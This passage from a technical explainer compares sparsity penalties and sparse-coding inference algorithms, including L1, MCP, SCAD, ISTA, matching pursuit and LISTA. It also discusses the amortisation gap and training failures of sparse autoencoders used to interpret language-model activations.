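| MCP, γ > 1 | λt − t²/(2γ) up to γλ; then γλ²/2 | λ − t/γ up to γλ; then 0 | 0 up to λ; γ(x − λ)/(γ − 1) up to γλ; then x |
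| Tanh, s > 0 | λ tanh(t/s) | (λ/s)(1 − tanh²(t/s)) | 0 up to a threshold, then a numerical solution of t + (λ/s)(1 − tanh²(t/s)) = x |

SCAD stands for "smoothly clipped absolute deviation" and MCP for "minimax concave penalty". For Lp with p = ½, the threshold is 1.5λ^(2/3), and just above it the code jumps from 0 to λ^(2/3). If ε is at least √λ, the log-sum rule has a threshold of λ/ε and no jump. With a smaller ε, it also jumps.

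The next table shows how the rules differ when λ = 1, p = ½, ε = 1, a = 3.7, γ = 3 and s = 1.

| Reading | L0 | L1 | Lp | Log-sum | SCAD | MCP | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.77 | 4.83 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

Ma, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Transformed ℓ1 Regularization for Learning Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, repeat three requirements that statisticians often place on a penalty. It should set small entries exactly to zero, leave large entries unbiased, and give a result that changes continuously with the data. L0 fails the third requirement, because a tiny change in the reading can switch a factor from 0 to λ. L1 fails the second. SCAD and MCP meet all three, but no convex penalty can. Producing exact zeros requires a positive derivative near zero, and avoiding bias requires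 the derivative to fall to zero for large entries, but a convex penalty's derivative never decreases.

Zhang (2010), in *Nearly Unbiased Variable Selection under Minimax Concave Penalty*, considers penalties whose derivative starts at λ and reaches zero by the time the coefficient's magnitude is γλ. The steepest rate at which the derivative falls is the penalty's maximum concavity κ, which measures how far the penalty is from convex. MCP is named for minimizing this maximum. Its derivative falls in a straight line from λ to zero, which keeps the steepest rate as low as possible, at 1/γ. SCAD's derivative stays at λ for a while and then has to fall faster, at 1/(a − 1).

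### Shrinkage

Suppose that one factor is active at strength 5, without noise, and λ = 1. Under L1, the loss for a code of t is ½(5 − t)² + t. The correct code, t = 5, fits perfectly but has a loss of 5. The loss is lowest at t = 4, where it is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so L1 returns 4. Under MCP with γ = 3, the penalty is 1.5 for every strength above 3. Lowering the code slightly from 5 would worsen the fit without reducing the penalty, so MCP returns 5. Hard thresholding also returns 5.

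This underestimation is called shrinkage. For a single atom the loss is λ whatever the strength, so a factor at strength 5 loses 20% and one at 1.25 loses 80%. Adding λ back to each active entry corrects it only if the active atoms are at right angles. In general, as long as L1 activates the right atoms with the right signs, the losses are

λ(W_AᵀW_A)⁻¹s,

where W_A contains the active atoms and s the signs of their strengths. Two positive factors whose atoms have an inner product of 0.5 lose 0.67λ each. If the inner product is −0.5, they lose 2λ each.

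The log-sum penalty reduces shrinkage but does not remove it. Furuhashi, Kuroda and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the penalty's continued, if slow, growth as the strength increases, in *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties*. A large strength t shrinks by about λ/t. The Lp penalty leaves a little shrinkage for the same reason.

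### When L1 activates the wrong factors

A researcher who only wants to know which factors are active might accept some shrinkage. But L1 can also activate the wrong ones. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, give a small example whose dictionary has the rows (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so its atoms are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Only the second factor is active, at strength 1, and the activation is (1, 1). The codes that fit exactly are

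z = (t, 1 − 3t, t), for any number t.

The absolute values in the true code, at t = 0, sum to 1. At t = 1/3 the code is (1/3, 0, 1/3), whose absolute values sum to 2/3. L1 minimisation therefore returns two false factors and gives the true one a coefficient of zero.

Candès and colleagues then weight the three entries by 3, 1 and 3 in the L1 penalty. The true code's penalty is still 1, but the wrong code's is now 2, so weighted L1 returns the true code. Any positive weights work if the second is less than a third of the sum of the other two.

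Scaling the atoms to unit length also fixes the example. The first and third atoms have length √5 and the second has length √2, so the strengths have to grow by those factors to produce the same activation. The true code becomes (0, 1.41, 0), with a sum of 1.41, and the wrong one becomes (0.75, 0, 0.75), with a sum of 1.49, so L1 now selects the true code. The margin is narrow, but by the coherence guarantee, L1 recovers any single active factor when the atoms have unit length and no two lie on the same line. Without this scaling, L1 penalizes long atoms less because they need less strength to produce the same activation.

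The smaller L1 penalty on longer atoms is a bigger problem when the dictionary is also learned, because training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the atoms, without making any code sparser. SAEs with an L1 penalty therefore have to control atom length, for instance by rescaling every atom to length one after each training step.

Giving every atom unit length does not guarantee that L1 recovers the right factors when two are active together. For example, suppose the atoms in three dimensions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (8, 4, −1)/9, which all have length one. If the first two factors are active at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1, 0), and no other code with two or fewer active factors produces it. But the code (0, 0.5, 0.125, 1.125) also fits exactly, and its strengths sum to 1.75 rather than 2, so L1 returns three active factors, only one of which is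 correct. Requiring nonnegative strengths wouldn't help, because this code has no negative entries.

Shrinkage causes this failure. If the L1 solution used only the two true atoms, each strength would be 1 − λ and the residual would be (λ, λ, 0). The fourth atom's reading on that residual is 12/9 of λ, which exceeds the threshold λ, so the fourth factor becomes active. Reducing λ doesn't prevent this, because the residual and the threshold shrink in proportion.

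Zhang tested how much this harms variable selection when there are more samples than variables. The simulations had 300 noisy samples and 200 variables, many of them highly correlated, with 10, 20 or 40 truly non-zero coefficients of equal size. Even at its best penalty level, L1 selected exactly the right variables in 88%, 44% and 1% of 100 runs, respectively. MCP did so in 98%, 97% and 83%, and SCAD in 92%, 70% and 45%. Ordinary least squares has a unique solution in this setting, so L1's failures can't come from the ambiguity that overcomplete dictionaries introduce.

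### What non-convex penalties gain

In both small examples, a sufficiently non-convex penalty is lowest for the true code. With p = ½, the sum of |zᵢ|ᵖ in the example of Candès and colleagues is 1 for the true code and 1.15 for L1's answer, without any rescaling. In the four-atom example, the sums are 2 and 2.12. The order reverses in both examples when p exceeds roughly 0.62 or 0.63, so a penalty that is only slightly non-convex would give the same wrong answers as L1.

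Rick Chartrand showed in 2007 that replacing L1 with Lp, where p is below 1, allows exact recovery from substantially fewer measurements, under a weaker version of the restricted isometry condition. His theorem concerns the global minimum of the Lp objective, which an algorithm may not find.

SCAD and MCP come from statistics, where the main concern was bias. Jianqing Fan and Runze Li argued in 2001 that a penalty can avoid nearly all bias on large coefficients if it is constant beyond a second threshold. Zhang showed that, with high probability, a particular algorithm for MCP finds exactly the true non-zero entries and estimates them as well as if their positions were known in advance. This requires every small group of atoms to be well conditioned, much as in the restricted isometry property, and the weakest active factor to exceed a multiple of the noise threshold that grows with γ. L1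 needs an additional condition for correct selection, which rules out cases like the four-atom example. Zhang describes that condition as quite restrictive when many factors are active.

The requirement on the weakest factor matters for neural networks because MCP is nearly unbiased only for strong factors. It can shrink a barely active factor or set it to zero.

### What they cost

A non-convex objective can have local minima that are not global, as the example from Candès and colleagues shows. Along the line of codes that fit, the wrong code (1/3, 0, 1/3) is a local minimum of the log-sum penalty for every ε, and of Lp for every p below 1. Moving slightly away from it makes the second entry non-zero, which raises the penalty more than shrinking the other two entries lowers it. An algorithm that starts near the wrong code will therefore stay there, even though the true code has a lower penalty.

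Finding the global minimum is NP-hard for L0 and for Lp with any fixed p between 0 and 1. The derivative of Lp is infinite at zero, so the all-zero code is a local minimum for every activation, and any entry that reaches zero can get stuck there.

With an overcomplete dictionary, even a mild penalty such as MCP with a large γ cannot make the whole objective convex. The reconstruction error is flat along changes to the code that leave the reconstructed activation unchanged, so it cannot offset any concavity in the penalty along those directions. Zhang instead seeks convexity only on small groups of atoms. If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property with constant δ at a given group size, the objective is convex on every group of that size when γ exceeds 1/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.4, the threshold is about 1.67.

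Non-convex penalties also take longer to compute. Du (2025), in *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood*, simulated regressions with 200 samples and 1,000 variables, ten of which had a coefficient of 1. The same algorithm, which updates one coefficient at a time, took 31 seconds on average with L1, 86 with SCAD and 92 with MCP. But SCAD and MCP could select the right number of variables and achieve a low error at the same λ, while L1 could not. L1 had its lowest error at λ = 0.12, where it selected far more than ten variables, and it selected the right number only when λ was above 0.35, where its error was high.

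### A guarantee for every stationary point

Local minima do less harm if all of them are close to the truth. Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity*, prove that this is the case under stated conditions. Their result covers every stationary point, meaning every point where a descent algorithm could come to rest. In the notation used here, with α measuring how well the dictionary distinguishes codes and κ the maximum concavity of the penalty, each stationary point ẑ of an SCAD or MCP objective satisfies

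‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 6λ√k / (4α − 3κ).

The conditions are roughly these:

- The reconstruction error grows at least as fast as α times the squared change in the code, for changes that are close to sparse.
- α is larger than ¾κ.
- λ is at least four times the largest reading that the noise produces on any atom.
- The search considers only codes whose absolute values sum to at most some bound R, and the number of dimensions is large compared with R² log m.

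Loh and Wainwright also ran a descent algorithm from many starting points. It reached different local minima, all with similarly small errors. Some simulations gave good results even when α was below ¾κ, but results worsened when α was much smaller.

The theorem doesn't show that a non-convex penalty beats L1. With α = 0.6, the bound is 2.5λ√k for L1, where κ is zero, and 4.3λ√k for MCP with γ = 3. Concavity therefore weakens the guarantee, and the argument for MCP has to rest on results like Zhang's. Loh and Wainwright do show that, where their conditions hold, a bad starting point can't lead MCP to a badly wrong solution.

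It is doubtful whether the conditions hold for a network's dictionary. Similar atoms are hard to tell apart, and a pair with an inner product of c limits α to roughly 1 − c. With γ = 3, a single pair with an inner product above about 0.75 violates the second condition. Raising γ to 10 would move this limit to about 0.92, but the penalty would then somewhat shrink strengths up to 10λ. The theorem also assumes a fixed dictionary, so it does not rule out SAE training ending at a bad one.

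The theorem does not cover Lp because the penalty's slope is infinite at zero. It covers the log-sum penalty, whose maximum concavity is λ/ε², but a small ε makes the concavity too large to satisfy the condition on α.

### Ways around bad local minima

#### Reweighted L1

The weights (3, 1, 3) in the small example came from knowing the answer. Candès and colleagues propose to estimate the weights instead:

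1. Solve the ordinary L1 problem.
2. Give each entry the weight 1/(|zᵢ| + ε), using the code just found.
3. Solve the weighted L1 problem, and repeat from step 2.

Every round is a convex problem that standard L1 software can solve. The weights are the derivative of the log-sum penalty at the current code, so each round replaces the log-sum curve with its tangent. The curve lies below its tangents, so the log-sum cost never increases from one round to the next. The same approach works for other concave penalties. With MCP, the weight is λ − |zᵢ|/γ, or zero when |zᵢ| exceeds γλ.

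Candès and colleagues measured the benefit on random codes with 256 entries, varying how many were non-zero. The non-zero entries had random positions and Gaussian strengths. For each setting, the researchers ran 500 trials, multiplying each code by a random dictionary to get 100 noiseless measurements. Ordinary L1 reliably recovered codes with up to about 25 non-zero entries. Four rounds of reweighting raised this to about 33, reducing the measurements needed per non-zero entry from about 4 to 3. The best ε was around a tenth of the typical strength, though the exact value didn't matter much.

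In a second test, with 128 measurements and 100 trials per type of signal, the gain nearly disappeared when all non-zero strengths were +1 or −1. Candès and colleagues suggest that reweighting relies on L1 identifying a few large entries early. Giving these entries low weights then makes the smaller ones easier to find. If a network's active factors mostly have similar strengths, no entries stand out in this way, so reweighting should help little.

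Reweighting can also reinforce a mistake. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary L1 returns (1/3, 0, 1/3). With ε = 0.1, the next weights are about (2.3, 10, 2.3). The missing factor now has the largest weight, so the algorithm returns the same wrong code in every later round, and changing ε doesn't help. Starting from (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) would have led to the true code, but the activation gives no reason to choose that start.

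#### Refitting after selection

A simpler remedy for shrinkage keeps the convex penalty. One uses it only to choose the active atoms and then computes their strengths by ordinary least squares. Candès and colleagues tried this on noisy data with 72 measurements and 8 non-zero entries out of 256. Their starting point was the Dantzig selector, a close relative of L1 that also minimises the sum of absolute values. In one trial they reported these errors:

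| | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1.46 | 0.57 |
| Reweighted | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Most of the original error therefore came from shrinkage, which refitting removed. But refitting couldn't change which atoms had been selected, and the unweighted version had selected four false ones. Over 5,000 trials, reweighting reduced the average number of false entries after refitting from 3.25 to 0.5, while the average number of correct detections hardly changed (7.86 and 7.80 out of 8).

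#### Gradual lowering of p

Another approach starts with the convex problem at p = 1 and lowers p in small steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The early, nearly convex stages are meant to bring the code close to the right minimum before bad local minima become deep. Similarly, Zhang's algorithm for MCP starts from an all-zero code under a very large λ and exactly tracks the solution as λ decreases.

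Gradual methods make a good start more likely but can't guarantee one. In the two-dimensional example, lowering p fails for the same reason as reweighting. The solution at p = 1 is already the wrong code, and it remains a local minimum at every smaller p.

#### Sparse Bayesian learning

Sparse Bayesian learning assumes that each entry of the code comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and its own unknown variance. Instead of penalising the code directly, it chooses the variances that make the observed activation most probable, averaging over all possible codes. Most of the variances typically go to zero, which removes the corresponding factors from the code. Because of the averaging, the objective tends to have fewer local minima than a comparable penalty on the code itself.

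For a single atom and noise of variance σ², the result is zero for readings up to σ and x − σ²/x above that. A reading of 5 with σ = 1 gives 4.8. The shrinkage is small and declines as the reading grows, much as it does for the log-sum penalty. Furuhashi and colleagues name two drawbacks. The method mostly relies on the noise being Gaussian, and it typically requires matrix inversions that become prohibitive in high dimensions. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, one inversion takes on the order of 7 × 10¹⁰ operations, and each activation needs many inversions. The method is therefore hardly practical for millions of activations, though it could serve as a check on a small sample.

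### What speaks for each penalty

L1 is the sensible default for computing very many codes, or codes that others need to reproduce, since the result does not depend on a starting point. It is also adequate if the factors' strengths matter little or will be re-estimated by least squares. The false factors it selects are a stronger reason to consider another penalty than its errors in the strengths, and they matter more when many overlapping atoms are active together.

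MCP is the best-supported choice when factor strengths matter, for example when a researcher wants to know how much a factor contributed to an activation. SCAD has the same advantages on strong factors, but in Zhang's simulations it selected the right variables less often. With either penalty, it makes sense to start from the L1 solution and also try several other starting points. If different starting points lead to different codes with nearly equal objective values, the activation probably doesn't determine the code well.

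The main advantage of the log-sum penalty is that anyone with an L1 solver can use it through reweighting. It suits factors whose strengths vary widely. Lp has the clearest theory of exact recovery, but its infinite slope at zero makes gradient-based training awkward unless one smooths the penalty there. Tanh is easier to train with because it is bounded and smooth for positive entries, and Anthropic researchers have tried it in SAEs. Its drawback is that it barely shrinks entries well above s, including those that belong to false factors.

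L0 remains the natural objective if the aim is to find the fewest factors that explain an activation. Fixing the number of non-zero entries in advance avoids choosing a penalty per factor, but finding the best set of factors is just as hard.

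## Computing the codes and learning the dictionary

A penalty determines which code is best, but a researcher still has to find that code for each activation. Iterative algorithms start from a rough code and improve it until it stops changing. An SAE instead produces the code in one pass, which takes much less computation but is less accurate.

### Iterative soft thresholding

Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty when the dictionary is known. It starts from the all-zero code and repeats four operations:

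1. Compute the residual y − Wz, which is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom.
3. Add 1/L times these readings to the code.
4. Apply soft thresholding with a threshold of λ/L.

The number L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, because a smaller L gives larger steps, which could overshoot. Operation 3 reduces the reconstruction error and operation 4 reduces the penalty. For a non-convex penalty, one can replace soft thresholding with the rule for that penalty, but the result may depend on the starting code.

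In the three-atom example, L is 2. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the third atom, and λ = 0.1, ISTA produces these codes:

| Step | Code |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.75, 0.95) |
| 2 | (0.54, 0.745, 0.96) |
| 50 | (0.25, 0.36, 1.44) |
| 96 | (0, 0, 1.89) |

The first step activates all three factors because every atom overlaps with the activation. This code already reconstructs the activation well, so only the penalty pushes it to become sparser. The third entry then grows by about 0.01 per step. The false factors' entries reach zero at step 96, after which the third entry approaches 1.9, the true strength minus the usual L1 shrinkage.

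The objective falls much faster than the false factors disappear. It starts at 2, reaches 0.23 after one step, and has a minimum of 0.195. Someone who stopped when the objective was nearly flat would report three active factors instead of one.

ISTA can be even slower with a very overcomplete dictionary. When the atoms have unit length, the eigenvalues of WᵀW sum to m, and at most d of them are non-zero, so the largest, L, is at least m/d. With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, each step adds at most 1/244 of the readings to the code.

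Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that the gap between ISTA's objective and the minimum is at most proportional to 1/n after n steps. Their faster version, FISTA, improves this bound to 1/n² with almost no extra computation per step. Before each ISTA step, it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change. This extra move grows relative to the last change over time, so steady progress in one direction speeds up. In the three-atom example, FISTA removes both false factors after 25 steps. In Beck and Teboulle's tests on blurred images, it was several orders of magnitude faster than ISTA.

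Coordinate descent changes one entry of the code at a time, choosing the entry that would change most. In the example, it needs one step. Setting the third entry to 1.9 leaves readings of 0.06 and 0.08 for the other two atoms, both below the threshold of 0.1. Gregor and LeCun (2010) report in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* that coordinate descent consistently gives better approximations than FISTA with considerably fewer operations. However, the fast form of coordinate descent uses a table of the overlaps between all pairs of atoms, which would have 10¹² entries for a million atoms.

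### Hard thresholding and matching pursuit

Iterative hard thresholding fixes the number of active factors, k, in advance. Each step adds a multiple of the readings to the code, as in ISTA, but then keeps the k largest entries unchanged and sets the others to zero. An atom that enters the code early can leave it later if another atom fits better. Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies showed that the method recovers every k-sparse code if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property at order 3k with a small enough constant.

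Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time:

1. Find the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, and add it to the selected atoms.
2. Recompute the strengths of all selected atoms by least squares.
3. Compute the new residual, and repeat until there are k atoms or the residual is small enough.

O'Neill and colleagues describe orthogonal matching pursuit as an efficient alternative to convex optimisation. It needs only about as many rounds as there are active factors, and its least-squares step avoids shrinkage, but it never removes an atom it has selected. Joel Tropp proved in 2004 that it recovers every k-sparse code when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. The same condition guarantees recovery with L1.

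With k = 1, both methods solve the three-atom example immediately, because the third atom has the largest reading. Both fail on the four-atom dictionary from the discussion of L1 when the first two factors are active at strength 1. The fourth atom has a reading of 1.33, while the two correct atoms have readings of 1, so matching pursuit selects the fourth atom first, then the second and the third. It ends with the same wrong code as L1, (0, 0.5, 0.125, 1.125). Iterative hard thresholding with k = 2 and a step size of 1 settles on the second and fourth atoms, at strengths of 0.51 and 1.11.

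### Alternating between codes and atoms

When the dictionary is also unknown, the classical approach alternates between computing the codes and updating the dictionary. It starts with a random dictionary and computes sparse codes for a batch of activations using any of the methods above. It then holds the codes fixed, changes the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error, and rescales them to length one. These two stages repeat until the dictionary stops changing.

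With fixed codes, finding the best dictionary is an ordinary least-squares problem apart from the length constraint. Olshausen and Field took a small gradient step towards the solution each time. K-SVD, a popular later method, updates one atom at a time. It collects the activations whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all other atoms. It then chooses the atom's direction and strengths to best fit the remainder.

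Each stage can be convex, but the joint problem is not. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Swapping two atoms in a perfect dictionary, along with their strengths, gives another perfect dictionary, but the average of the two contains the same atom twice and fits badly. So alternating between the stages can reduce the objective every time and still end at a poor dictionary.

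It can still work well on small problems. O'Neill and colleagues tried a standard software implementation on their synthetic problem with 16 factors, and it recovered both codes and atoms significantly better than their own basic SAE and sparse coding methods, which were trained by gradient descent.

The main obstacle for language models is the amount of computation required. An encoder multiplies each activation by one large matrix, while a hundred ISTA steps multiply by a matrix of that size at least a hundred times. Dictionary learning repeats these steps for every activation each time the dictionary changes.

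### An SAE encoder as one thresholding step

If ISTA starts from zero and stops after one step, the code is the soft-thresholded version of Wᵀy/L. For nonnegative codes, soft thresholding is the same as subtracting the threshold and applying a ReLU. The result has the form

z = ReLU(W_e y + b),

with W_e = Wᵀ/L and every entry of b equal to −λ/L. This is the formula for a standard SAE encoder. Training can give the encoder other weights and biases, but it still computes one set of readings and thresholds each reading separately.

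Gregor and LeCun studied this connection in 2010. Their baseline was a one-pass predictor developed to speed up image recognition in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2010). It multiplied the input by a matrix and applied tanh, which rarely gives values near zero because it is steep there. Replacing tanh with soft thresholding solved that problem, but similar atoms still did not compete. If two atoms represent edges at slightly different angles, an edge that matches one will activate both.

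ISTA avoids this by feeding the code back into the calculation. Its update can also be written as

z ← soft(W_e y + Sz), where S = I − WᵀW/L.

The off-diagonal entries of S are the overlaps between atoms multiplied by −1/L. An active factor therefore lowers the readings of factors with similar atoms, an effect called explaining away.

Gregor and LeCun's method, LISTA (for "learned ISTA"), keeps this structure but fixes the number of rounds, for example at three. It learns W_e, S and the thresholds instead of computing them from the dictionary. With no feedback rounds, LISTA reduces to the one-pass encoder. The training data are activations paired with their best L1 codes, which Gregor and LeCun computed with coordinate descent. They also built a learned version of coordinate descent, which reached the same approximation error as the original with about a tenth of the computation.

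A few steps of LISTA can beat the same number of steps of ISTA or FISTA, even though those algorithms have proven convergence, because LISTA has to work only on inputs like those it was trained on. ISTA and FISTA have to work for any input, and Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that they exploit neither the structure of the particular problem nor the distribution of the inputs. LISTA may do badly on inputs unlike its training data, and running it for more steps than it was trained for may not bring it closer to the best code. It also needs a known dictionary, and since it is trained to match L1 codes, it learns to reproduce their errors.

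#### Where one pass goes wrong

Suppose an encoder for the three-atom dictionary computes the inner product of the activation with each atom, leaves values above 1.8 unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

| Activation | Readings | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Twice atom 3 | (1.2, 1.6, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Three times atom 2 | (0, 3, 2.4) | (0, 3, 2.4) |

The first code is correct, but the second contains a false third factor at strength 2.4. A threshold above 2.4 would remove it, but would also miss the true third factor at strength 2. Training the encoder weights separately from the dictionary gives only limited help. If each factor can occur alone at any strength from 2 to 3, no read-out vector and threshold can detect the third factor without false alarms. Detection without false alarms is possible only when the strongest factor is less than 1.4 times as strong as the weakest.

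Per-sample inference avoids this mistake. When the input is three times atom 2, coordinate descent with λ = 0.1 first sets the second entry to 2.9. That lowers the third atom's reading from 2.4 to 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1, so the third factor stays off.

One pass does find the right factors under a condition that extends the earlier one for linear read-outs to unequal strengths. Let z_min and z_max be the smallest and largest absolute strengths of the active factors. Active factors then have readings of at least z_min − (k − 1)μz_max and inactive ones of at most kμz_max, so a threshold can separate them whenever

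z_min / z_max > (2k − 1)μ.

If the encoder uses the same threshold for every input, z_min and z_max must be taken over all inputs. In the example, z_min/z_max is 2/3 and (2k − 1)μ is 0.8, so the condition fails. An encoder that keeps the k largest readings of each input needs the condition to hold only within each input, and it decodes both activations correctly with k = 1.

For a random dictionary with a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.11. With three active factors, the condition requires the weakest to be at least 55% as strong as the strongest. Matching pursuit is guaranteed to recover up to five active factors of any strength, because it subtracts the strong factors before finding the weak ones. Both guarantees cover the worst case, so either method may succeed well beyond these limits.

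### The amortisation gap

Even when one pass finds the right factors, interference usually distorts their strengths. O'Neill and colleagues prove that if m > d and codes can have up to k ≥ 2 active factors, an SAE encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU cannot recover every k-sparse code exactly, even if the dictionary satisfies the conditions for unique recovery. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap, because the encoder amortises inference by applying the same learned function to every input instead of solving for each code separately.

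The proof combines the dictionary and the encoder into one m-by-m matrix A = W_eW, which maps the true strengths to the readings. The argument for nonnegative strengths is short:

1. If only factor i is active, its reading must equal its strength, so A_ii = 1.
2. If factor j is active as well, the reading for i must stay the same. This means that j cannot contribute to it, so A_ij = 0.
3. The same applies to every pair, so A must be the identity matrix, which has rank m.
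4. But A passes through the d-dimensional activation, so its rank is at most d, which is a contradiction.

O'Neill and colleagues prove the result for an encoder without a bias and state that it extends to one with a bias. A short argument supports this for nonnegative factors that can have any strength, because a factor's reading can equal its strength at every strength only if its bias is zero. The argument requires k ≥ 2, because when only one factor is active, the unwanted readings can be negative, and the ReLU then removes them. That is why Cui and colleagues could prove exact recovery for factors that occur one at a time and whose atoms have no positive inner products.

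The theorem does not give the size of the gap. It also concerns exact strengths, so it is compatible with the condition above, under which an encoder reliably finds which factors are active. If there is no noise, a least-squares fit on the atoms for those factors then recovers their strengths exactly.

The theorem is consistent with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes, such as those by Rangamani and others (2018) and Nguyen and others (2019), which O'Neill and colleagues discuss. These proofs assume that the weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a suitable random distribution. They show approximate recovery, or recovery with high probability, so an encoder can succeed on most inputs and still fail on some of the k-sparse codes that the theorem covers. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers, such as LISTA.

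#### Early experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap mostly on their 16-factor synthetic problem. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between the true factors and the latents matched to them.

Among encoders trained directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard SAE encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 factors, 200 dimensions and 20 active factors. When the true dictionary was given, per-sample optimisation starting from the SAE's codes did best. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes from 1,024 training samples, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher on the codes than the other methods, and about 10% higher than the SAE on the atoms. Per-sample optimisation with the SAE's learned dictionary was about as good as the SAE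 encoder, so it did not make up for wrong atoms.

These numbers are hard to generalise for two reasons. The true strengths came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU encoder can't output negative numbers. This may explain part of the advantage of sparse coding, which allows both signs. Also, 8 dimensions is close to the limit for recovering 3 active factors out of 16. The estimate k ln(m/k) gives a minimum of 5 dimensions, or 10 with the constant of about 2 that simulations suggest. The advantage of sparse coding was larger in settings where theory predicts that recovery is possible.

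They also trained three methods on activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using 406 million tokens. The activations had 768 dimensions, and each method used 16,896 latents. They then had GPT-4o score 500 latents per method on the same kind of automated interpretability test that Cui and colleagues used. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and a per-sample method. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the per-sample method's low score to poor tuning, but they don't explain why the two encoders' scores differ.

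These are early results from one layer of one small model. Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple because a more powerful one might extract factors that the language model itself does not use. High scores don't rule this out, because an encoder with a hidden layer could compute a clear, easily described property from information in the activation even if the model never computes that property.

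### Why joint training can settle on wrong atoms

An SAE trains its encoder and decoder together, so errors in the atoms affect the codes, and vice versa. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses this process for SAEs and related methods, using a simplified loss that considers only inputs where one factor is active. This loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed. It is also convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, as long as no latent starts or stops responding to a factor. This resembles the alternation between codes and dictionary in classical dictionary learning.

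The approximation has a proven error bound when each factor is active on at most 1/m of inputs, or an average of at most one active factor per input. The synthetic benchmark in the same paper has 1,000 factors, each active on 1% of inputs, so about ten are active per input. The theory explains possible failures in an extremely sparse case, but its bound does not cover the benchmark.

One kind of failure is perfect reconstruction with wrong atoms. Suppose that there are two factors with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that an SAE has three latents:

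| Latent | Encoder output for (y₁, y₂) | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(y₁ + y₂) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | ReLU(y₁ − y₂) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | ReLU(y₂ − y₁) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

For the activation (1, 0), latents 1 and 2 are active and their columns add up to (1, 0). For (0, 1), latents 1 and 3 are active and their columns add up to (0, 1). The reconstruction is perfect, yet every learned atom is at least 45 degrees away from both true atoms. Tang and colleagues show that solutions like this can exist in general, and they found one on synthetic data, but their result concerns only the reconstruction error. In this example, an L1 penalty would be lower for the true solution. When one factor is active at strength 1, the strengths sum to 1 in the true solution and to 1.41 in the wrong one, once its atoms are scaled to unit length. An encoder that allows only one active latent would rule out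 the wrong solution.

#### Spurious minima

Training can also stop at a solution with a higher loss than necessary. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two true atoms and two latents, where only the latent with the larger reading can be active. Latent 1 responds equally to both factors and has the decoder column (0.5, 0.5), while latent 2 is dead (never active). This column is the best one for the encoder because it is the average of the two atoms. As long as the same latent stays active on each input, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss, even though a perfect solution exists.

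They call this a partial minimum and prove that such minima are common. There is one for every achievable way of dividing the factors among the latents that assigns several factors to at least one latent.

A partial minimum is weaker than a true local minimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together might still reduce the loss. In the example, if both latents could be active at once, a small joint change to latent 2's encoder and decoder would reduce the loss, so training could escape. But when only one latent can be active, latent 1 still has the larger reading after any small change, so latent 2 stays dead. The theorem shows where training could stall, but not how often it does.

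One remedy for this failure is resampling, which gives dead latents new weights during training. Tang and colleagues tested it on an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it lowered the final loss. A lower loss is expected if dead latents had been holding training back, but it does not show that the new atoms are correct.

#### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring to reduce the number of wrong solutions. The method adds a penalty that pulls a few of the SAE's encoder rows and decoder columns towards known factor directions. The other latents remain free, and Tang and colleagues hope that anchoring some factors makes the rest easier to recover.

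On their synthetic benchmark, with 1,000 factors in 768 dimensions, they counted a factor as recovered if the absolute inner product between its atom and a latent's encoder direction exceeded 0.95. They excluded the anchored factors from the count. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active per input, and from 84.8% to 89.4% for one that lets the number vary between inputs. An SAE with a plain ReLU recovered none of the factors with or without anchoring. The choice of sparsity rule therefore affected recovery far more than anchoring did.

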